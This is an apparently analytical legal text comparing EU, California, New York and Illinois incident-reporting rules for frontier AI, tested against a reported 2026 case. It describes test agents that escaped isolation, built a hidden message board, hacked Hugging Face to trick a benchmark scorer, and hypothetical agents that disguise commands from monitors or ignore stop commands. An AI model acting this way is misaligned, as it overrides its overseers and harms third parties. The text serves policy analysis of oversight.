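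In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent the information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, because the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Constantin (2026) relayed this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients, but said the questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The requests do not seem to have led to a finding of a breach or a fine by the start of December 2026.

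### Models that are not yet on the market

Article 55 may not have applied to both companies' break-ins, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for such work before release. On this reading, a developer does not have to report incidents involving a model that exists only in its laboratory. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exclusion probably put the attack outside the reporting rules.

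Digital SME, a lobby for small technology firms, takes the opposite view because one of the models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe when OpenAI tested it. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test, but that should not matter, since the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as the same model. This argument does not require a broad reading of the Act, but it depends on a released model having taken part, and the attack also involved a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released.

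A Commission official has argued more broadly that the Act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) says it is unclear how this applies to an escape. The phrase seems to describe planned trials, and the escape was unplanned. But it would be odd if a company had to report a serious incident when it ran a test on the open internet but not when its containment failed.

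Other parts of the Act also suggest that its drafters had unreleased models in mind. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the preamble (European Commission, *Recital 115*) applies the reporting duty to serious incidents caused by either. A provider may also have to notify the Commission before its model reaches the computing threshold. But "development" could mean further work on a model already on sale, and a preamble cannot override an explicit exclusion.

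*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also considers models that a company uses internally without selling them. Arguments for covering this use include that the Act applies to systems put into service, not just those sold, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. Arguments against include the Act's exclusions for testing and for models developed and used solely for scientific research. A company would struggle to claim the research exclusion for an unreleased model that writes most of its software.

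*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future incidents. The hardest case would be an escape by an unreleased model alone. Signatories to the Code promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but this would not settle the case, because the Code takes its definition of a general-purpose model from the Act. By September 2026, lawmakers and legal experts were discussing whether to amend the Act to cover models still in testing.

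## California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and is clearer than the EU rules about unreleased models. The duty to report begins when a company starts training a frontier model, and it covers the company's internal use of its models as well as the products it sells. The law's weakness is its reporting threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", but three of the four kinds of incident qualify only after somebody has been harmed.

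### The four kinds of incident

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, if "death or bodily injury" follows
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this kills or injures someone
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside any evaluation meant to provoke such behaviour

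Deception is the only kind that requires no harm.

Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft leads to an injury. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report such a theft. Suppose intruders copy a model's weights in January and the company notices in February. In June the intruders use their copy to attack a hospital's network, injuring a patient. In September the police trace the attack to the stolen model and tell the company. The theft became a critical safety incident in June, but the company's time to report starts in September, eight months after the break-in.

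The Act does not define "loss of control" or specify whose control the model must have escaped. An agent that ignores its developer's stop command surely qualifies. An agent that goes far beyond a customer's instructions is a harder case, since the developer may still be able to switch it off. Any bodily injury is enough, even a minor burn, but property damage does not count here. If a runaway agent destroyed $900 million worth of a company's data and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control.

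### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold for large-scale harm and limits which cases of deception a developer must report.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. All of this harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

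- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The condition that a model acted without human oversight applies to cyberattacks and crimes but not to weapons. A model's help counts if a terrorist consults it at every step of making a nerve agent, but an attack on banks that costs them $2 billion doesn't count if a criminal directs the model step by step. A developer therefore doesn't have to report its model's part in ordinary hacking, however costly, as long as a person was supervising the model.

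The exclusions narrow the definition further. A model's output doesn't count if people could get the same information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count either, nor does harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share value is not property damage. If an attack costs a bank $300 million to repair and lowers its market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts towards the $1 billion threshold.

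The exclusion for public information would probably cause the most argument, because some of the knowledge needed to make weapons is already published. A developer could claim that its model had only repeated a textbook. That claim would be much weaker if the model had helped someone work out why an experiment kept failing, which a textbook can't do.

It is also unclear whether harm must reach the numbers in the definition of catastrophic risk before a developer has to report it. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and the attack kills 12 people. On a strict reading, the developer has nothing to report, because the risk of more than 50 casualties did not materialise. On a broader reading, the attack carried a risk of mass death and led to harm, which is enough to meet the definition of an incident. The strict reading fits the wording better, but the broader one has some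 support in a clause at the end that instructs courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes.

### Deceiving the developer

The provision on deception comes closest to a duty to report near misses. Suppose a developer uses an agent to write software, and a monitoring program blocks certain commands. If the agent disguises those commands so that the monitor misses them, it has deceived its developer and subverted a control during ordinary work.

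The company must still decide whether this behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that the agent was only finishing a routine job and that nobody was in danger. A regulator could answer that evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and that an agent able to hide commands during routine work could hide them during a cyberattack. Both arguments are reasonable. The company chooses between them before any official has heard of the event, and an unsure company has an obvious incentive to choose the first.

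The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it doesn't apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills. The provision also doesn't apply to an agent that misleads someone other than its own developer, such as a customer, a website or another company's security staff.

### How the threshold rose in 2025

SB 53 originally made harm a condition for reporting in fewer cases. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and Wiener used SB 53 to put the advice into law.

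*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, quoted the experts' observation that governments collect reports of malfunctions and near misses in other fields. The committee proposed widening the bill's list of reportable events, and Wiener agreed. By 5 September, when the text was nearly final, most of that added breadth had been removed.

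| Event | Draft with the committee's amendments, July 2025 | Act as passed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, modification or exfiltration | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct" | The same numbers, from a single incident only |
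| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Always reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model reaching, for the first time, a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable | Not reportable |

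The definition of catastrophic risk also changed. The July draft included a model's assistance in a cyberattack, whereas the Act includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The draft also covered all of a large developer's foundation models. The Act covers only those above the computing threshold and merely encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. The Act kept one July change that widened the bill, the committee's reduction of the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

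The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts in a second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September. One cut limited certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The committee gave no separate reason for it and explained all the cuts as a way "to address opposition concerns".

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained in July that companies might face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that the definitions covered things that existing software could do, such as assisting in a cyberattack. They added that a developer can't be expected to report incidents in systems that other companies have built on its model and control. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued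 that the list of incidents was already tightly defined and that companies were managing these risks without being required to report serious incidents.

Requiring harm answers the complaint about vagueness, since a death is easier to recognise than a dangerous capability. But the requirement suits weight theft badly. Developers have a fair chance of detecting a theft from systems they run, but they may never hear of an injury that a stolen copy causes on another continent. The change made the duty harder to apply and did nothing about the industry's objection that developers can't see what happens elsewhere. It also fits poorly with the purpose the committee still gave for the reports in September, which was to identify potential harms and deal with them before they became catastrophes.

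The Chamber of Commerce coalition welcomed the amendments but continued to oppose the bill unless the legislature changed it further. Anthropic supported the bill, writing that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. That seems generous for incident reporting, since a Stanford group found that only three of the 13 companies it had studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters.

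The Act's whistleblower provisions keep some of the older wording, under which a theft of weights still counts as a critical safety incident if it leads only to property damage. This wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't require companies to report anything. The protected employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. They may warn the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has yet been harmed and the company has no duty to report the danger. The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover the outside testers and auditors whom companies hire to look for such dangers.

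### The deadlines

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's September analysis, the report to the Office is still due within the 15 days.

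The 24-hour rule came from the committee, which asked in July whether 15 days was quick enough for an emergency when a New York bill allowed only 72 hours. Its example of an emergency was a developer detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. That example would probably not trigger the rule as passed, because the rule covers only critical safety incidents, and help with a weapon that nobody has used has not yet caused any harm. In practice the rule can apply to a deceptive model, or to an incident that has already hurt people and threatens to hurt more, such as an agent still active in a hospital's network. A developer that found the bioweapon would no doubt call the police anyway, but SB 53 would probably not require it to report within 24 hours.

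Industry groups objected that 15 days left no time for an investigation. The objection has limited force, because the state asks for so little information that a developer hardly needs to investigate before filing. A developer that learns more after filing may also send an amended report, but it doesn't have to, and the Act requires no final report or analysis of the cause.

### What a report contains

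The Office's reporting mechanism must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

Suppose an agent running equipment in a developer's own laboratory ignores a stop command on 2 March 2027 and burns a technician. The developer could cover all four items by reporting the date, that it lost control of a frontier model, which injured a person, that an agent operating laboratory equipment continued after a stop command, and that the model was in internal use.

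The Office would not know which model or version was involved, or whether customers were using the same one, so it could not tell who else was in danger. It also would not know how many hours the agent had run, or how often it had ignored a stop command without hurting anyone, so it could not tell whether such incidents were rare or common. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to report the model, the chain of events and eventually the root cause. California's list looks like a minimum, and the Office could add questions to its form, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige a developer to answer them.

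### Who must report and whom the state can fine

The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but the penalties in section 22757.15, including the maximum of $1 million for failing to report, apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. The Act sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident. CalMatters wrote that the law targets only companies above the revenue threshold, which is true of the fines but not of the duty to report.

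The gap matters most for a new company that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but has few customers. It may have a very capable model and less experience than its larger rivals in controlling such models. The Chamber of Commerce coalition, arguing from the opposite side, made a similar point when it said the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The July draft had graded penalties. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody could cost at most $10,000, and a company could avoid its first such fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. Repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger could cost up to $10 million each. The final text replaced these grades with a single maximum of $1 million, which lowered the possible penalty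 for the worst conduct and raised it for minor lapses. The industry coalition objected to the increase, calling $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error".

Two further provisions could keep incident reports from reaching California. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and failing to do so violates SB 53. The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California, so the state could be enforcing a reporting duty without receiving the reports. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might create such a conflict.

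### Who sees the reports

Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to file reports confidentially through an online portal, linked from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The Act does not require the Office to investigate an incident or warn others who might be at risk, and the Office has no power to order a developer to change anything. In the EU, by contrast, a national authority that receives a report about a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days.

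Officials who pass an incident report on to the legislature, the governor or another agency must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The legislature exempted the reports from the Public Records Act because, it said, disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense while a security flaw remains open, but the exemption has no time limit and still applies after the developer has fixed the flaw.

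The reports' effect will depend partly on the people reading them. An analysis for the Assembly's final debate, also called *SB 53* (2025), estimated that the Office's continuing costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on how many staff it needs. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the experts' report, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on how the agencies enforce it and what resources they have.

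### Summaries of internal-use risk

Under SB 53, large frontier developers send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule in writing. These summaries are the only documents under the law that regularly give the state information about models the public has never seen.

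The July draft would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites. The committee supported disclosure because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. The September text replaced publication with confidential summaries. The industry coalition still objected that a three-month cycle was unnecessary and that the state would hold information that criminals and foreign adversaries would want.

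A summary could describe a near miss, such as an agent that evaded its monitoring without causing harm, but the Act doesn't require this. The developer makes the assessment and writes the summary. Within the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read it. The provision that lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature or the federal government doesn't mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether the Office may share them.

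### The yearly report and the filings so far

From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures.

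It will be hard for the Office to describe incidents in detail while keeping companies anonymous, because so few companies train frontier models. If the Office reviewed two incidents in a year and described them fully, readers could probably guess which companies were involved. Readers would learn little from a total alone, because it could mix developers' reports with whichever public reports the Office chose to review, and the Act does not require the yearly report to cover the internal-use summaries. If the total were zero, readers could not tell whether no incidents had occurred or companies had missed them or judged them to be below the threshold.

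Official pages don't show whether any developer has filed an incident report. Cal OES gives no count. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no yearly report as filed, but the first was not yet due. The best-known candidate for an incident report was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the law did not cover it, a gap that Wiener has called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That same month, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

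## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident but give developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. New York's legislature first approved a different version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered some events that had hurt nobody.

### The threshold New York gave up

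The June text, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to report every "safety incident". One kind was a known case of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

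The other kinds required no harm. A developer had to report any of these events if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorised use of a model

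Suppose intruders copy the weights of a model that gave expert help with nerve agents in its developer's own tests. They can now remove the safeguards, which raises the risk of critical harm. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft, even if no one had used the copy.

An agent that breaks into another firm's server to finish a routine task is a harder case. Nobody asked for the break-in, and it would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, so a regulator could call it evidence that the model might do something far worse. The developer could reply that breaking into one server causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

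The text also didn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is the developer's previous estimate, any unwelcome discovery about a model's behaviour could count. If it is the actual danger to the public, a theft counts but the discovery of an old flaw does not, because the flaw already existed. Developers would have had to choose a reading themselves, and some would have chosen the one that suited them. But the absence of injuries alone would not have excused them from reporting.

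The June text was narrower in one respect. It covered only companies that had already trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training, so a company partway through its first big training run had no duty to report.

### The law as amended

Governor Kathy Hochul objected to a lack of "adequate specificity" in the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that she signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. New York governors can use this procedure to change a bill without vetoing it.

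The amending bill, S8828, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repealed and replaced the June text. Its definition of a critical safety incident lists the same four kinds as California's. The theft of the nerve-agent model is therefore reportable only if it leads to a death or injury. The break-in at the other firm's server is reportable only if somebody is hurt or the agent also deceived its own developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The new text keeps only that last condition from the June threshold.

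The amendment widened the law in two ways. Anyone who has begun to train a frontier model must now report, and the casualty threshold for large-scale harm fell from 100 or more to more than 50. The law still covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A Californian company's unreleased model may fall outside the law if the servers running the model and the staff using it are all outside the state.

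Developers must send reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office's form must cover the same four items as California's. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

The office could make New York's reports more useful than California's because it can write rules. The Act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" and lists information about what happened after an incident as one example. The office could use this power to demand a root-cause analysis, which neither state's statute requires. It is less certain that the office could also demand reports of near misses. The power covers any information that helps safety and transparency, and the list of examples is open-ended,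 but a developer would argue that a rule can't restore a threshold that the legislature repealed.

Large developers fund the office in proportional shares. They must also file a statement naming their owners and three contact people, and the office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. The office did not yet have a name when Davis Polk described the law after the March signing, and no proposed rules seem to have appeared since. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to draw on its experience regulating cybersecurity, where it has been a leader for almost a decade.

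The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the June text. As in California, these fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the office's first yearly report is due a year later.

### When the 72 hours start

New York's codified law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of "a determination" that one has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The law doesn't say which deadline applies when the two differ. The earlier one is the better reading, because a developer free to choose would always pick the determination, which comes later, and the reasonable-belief clause would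 have no effect. A developer might still argue that the clock starts at the determination, because the announcement quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, December 2025) mentioned only that trigger.

The reasonable-belief standard also makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by declining to reach a conclusion. The test is whether the company has learned enough facts to support that belief, and its engineers' messages and logs would be evidence of when it did.

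The difference is greatest when the cause is unclear. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model runs a factory's ventilation, and something goes wrong in March 2027.

| Date | What the developer knows | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The ventilation stopped and two workers went to hospital after breathing fumes; the factory suspects a faulty fan | Probably none |
| Tuesday 2 March, 10:00 | Logs show that the agent kept the fans off after a stop command, though an intruder may have been sending it instructions | Enough for a reasonable belief that a loss of control injured someone; the 72 hours start |
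| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | The intruder is still a possibility | Report due in New York |
| Tuesday 16 March | Engineers rule out an intruder | The developer can determine that an incident occurred |
| Wednesday 17 March | Nothing new | Report due in California, if the developer "discovered" the incident on 2 March |
| Wednesday 31 March | Nothing new | Report due in California, if it discovered the incident only on 16 March |

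New York's report is due 12 days before California's on the strict reading of "discovering" and 26 days before it on the lenient one. If New York's 72 hours ran only from a determination, its report would be due on 19 March, two days after California's strict deadline, so the starting point can matter more than the number of days allowed.

Reporting early increases the risk of error. On 5 March the developer can say only that an agent ignored a stop command, that two people were hurt, and that it hasn't ruled out an intruder. If there was an intruder, the event may not have been a loss of control, and the state will have a false report in its files. The developer may send a correction but doesn't have to, unless the new office makes a rule requiring one.

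If the same agent is still running the ventilation in other factories, the 24-hour rule for imminent danger may apply. New York and California both have this rule, so their deadlines differ less in the most urgent cases. But the 24 hours start when the developer "discovers" that an incident poses such a danger, and it is again unclear when that happens.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, the House passed it by 110 to 0, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

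Illinois also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. The 72 hours run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law doesn't mention a determination, so it avoids New York's ambiguity, and in the factory example the report is due on 5 March under any reading. Illinois also has the 24-hour rule and the same fines as New York.

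In Illinois, developers send incident reports to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for a fine. A developer that reports an incident is therefore writing directly to its potential opponent in court. In New York, reports go first to an office that can fine companies only for neglecting their registration duties, though it may forward the reports to the Attorney General. Developers will probably describe incidents more cautiously in Illinois than in New York as a result.

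### What the audits could check

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

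The Act calls for an audit of the developer's compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which deals mainly with the published safety framework. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15. Read literally, the Act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering developers' compliance with the law.

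The auditor can still get at the question indirectly. Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and requires the developer to follow it. If a framework says that staff must log every suspected loss of control and that a panel must decide within a day whether to report it, an auditor can compare the log with the panel's decisions and would notice an injury that never reached the panel. The auditor could also see the cases that the panel judged to be below the threshold, which no state official would otherwise see. If the framework says only that the company takes incidents seriously and acts promptly, the auditor has very little to compare. Because the developer writes the framework, it has considerable control over how thorough this part of the audit can be.

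Section 17 of the Act suggests that the drafters intended the audits to cover incident reporting. It lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois law, but only if that standard requires independent audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. That condition would be odd if the Illinois audits didn't cover incident reporting. This is a fair argument for the broader reading, though a developer would answer that the section creating the audit defines the audit's purpose.

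An auditor that finds an unreported incident has no duty to report it to the state. The finding could appear in the audit report as a material deviation from the framework. The developer must publish that report within 30 days and send it to the Agency and the Attorney General. It can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if it describes and justifies the redactions. An auditor also depends on what the company recorded. If the factory had blamed the fan and nobody had checked the agent's logs, an audit that sampled incident files would find nothing wrong.

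Employees may be a better source for such cases. Illinois protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities, with reasonable cause, that their company has violated SB 315. Failing to report an incident is a violation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

New York's bill originally required audits too, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On 15 May, the New York State Senate (2026) printed a bill by Senator Gounardes, the Act's sponsor, to add third-party verification.

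### The three state laws compared

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, says states disagree on key definitions. But the three enacted laws define an incident the same way and differ mainly in how reports reach the state and what happens next.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
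| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| If a developer follows a federal standard instead | State need not receive the report | State must receive a copy | State need not receive the report |
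| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| First yearly report due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

New York's rule on federal standards fixes a defect in California's law, since New York would still see each report. The shared definition complicates a national count, however. A company active in all three states must report the same incident three times, and each state then publishes anonymised, aggregated information. If each state's yearly report lists one incident, readers may not be able to tell whether there were three incidents or one.

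### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state AI laws for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of that provision, and 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing the freeze. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar new state obligations on AI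 developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but those are the areas these laws cover. More protective state laws would stand under Representative Trahan's rewritten version, according to her summary of 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), though the full text has not appeared. It would be difficult to decide whether New York's law is "more protective" than a federal law with a wider definition of an incident but a longer deadline.

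## The Hugging Face attack tested against each law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside researchers have since published far more about the attack than California's incident form covers. Their accounts make it possible to check whether and when each law would have required a report.

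### From May to July

The first sign came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in an internal store of software packages asking other agents for a missing file, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet. On 26 May an agent got online, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access. By 26 June agents had administrator access to the store, and on 4 July the volume of their activity knocked it offline.

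OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. The tests then resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling this incident didn't know the agents had built a message board.

The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. By 8 July agents had rebuilt the message board and were online again. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials already exposed on the web, and from 11 July agents broke into the company's production systems. They took source code and more credentials, according to Bloomberg's Metz and Stone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer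 content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking benchmarks. Nobody has reported a death or an injury.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It recognised that an AI agent had carried out the attack but didn't know whose agent it was. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes what came next. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents had meanwhile been gaining access to a research cluster on its own systems, and on 19 July an internal alert flagged unusual activity there. On 20 July the company found evidence that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

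### What the August reports cover

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, published a separate review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

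The reviewers also corrected the first account of the motive. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) had said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting them. OpenAI had also called the main model "pre-release", but said a week later that it was an internal research prototype never intended for the public. A report written within a few days of discovery would probably have contained both mistakes. The second could affect which law applies, because the EU's rules depend partly on whether a model is on the market or on its way there.

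OpenAI set the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers looked at almost nothing from before 7 July. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company investigated it. The review therefore can't settle what OpenAI should have done with the warnings of late May. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the reviewers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

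They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting. They stand by their findings, but that worry is a drawback of relying on access that a company can refuse next time.

### What officials and journalists said about SB 53

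On 10 August, the California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

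Snow's statement carries weight because his office runs the scheme, but it isn't a court ruling. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't explain how he applied the law's four kinds of incident. He also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings about falsified records, which are relevant to one of those four kinds.

Journalists have read the law similarly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that developers must disclose only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first claim omits deception of the developer, which is reportable even if it causes no harm. The second overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the deception category and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception. Mission Local mentions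 deception but also describes the exclusion as covering every kind of incident.

No ruling or official analysis seems to have gone through the four kinds one by one, so what follows is interpretation.

### The three kinds that require harm

Hundreds of agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI knew about it, and the obvious description is a loss of control. But SB 53 covers a loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights, only if it kills or injures someone.

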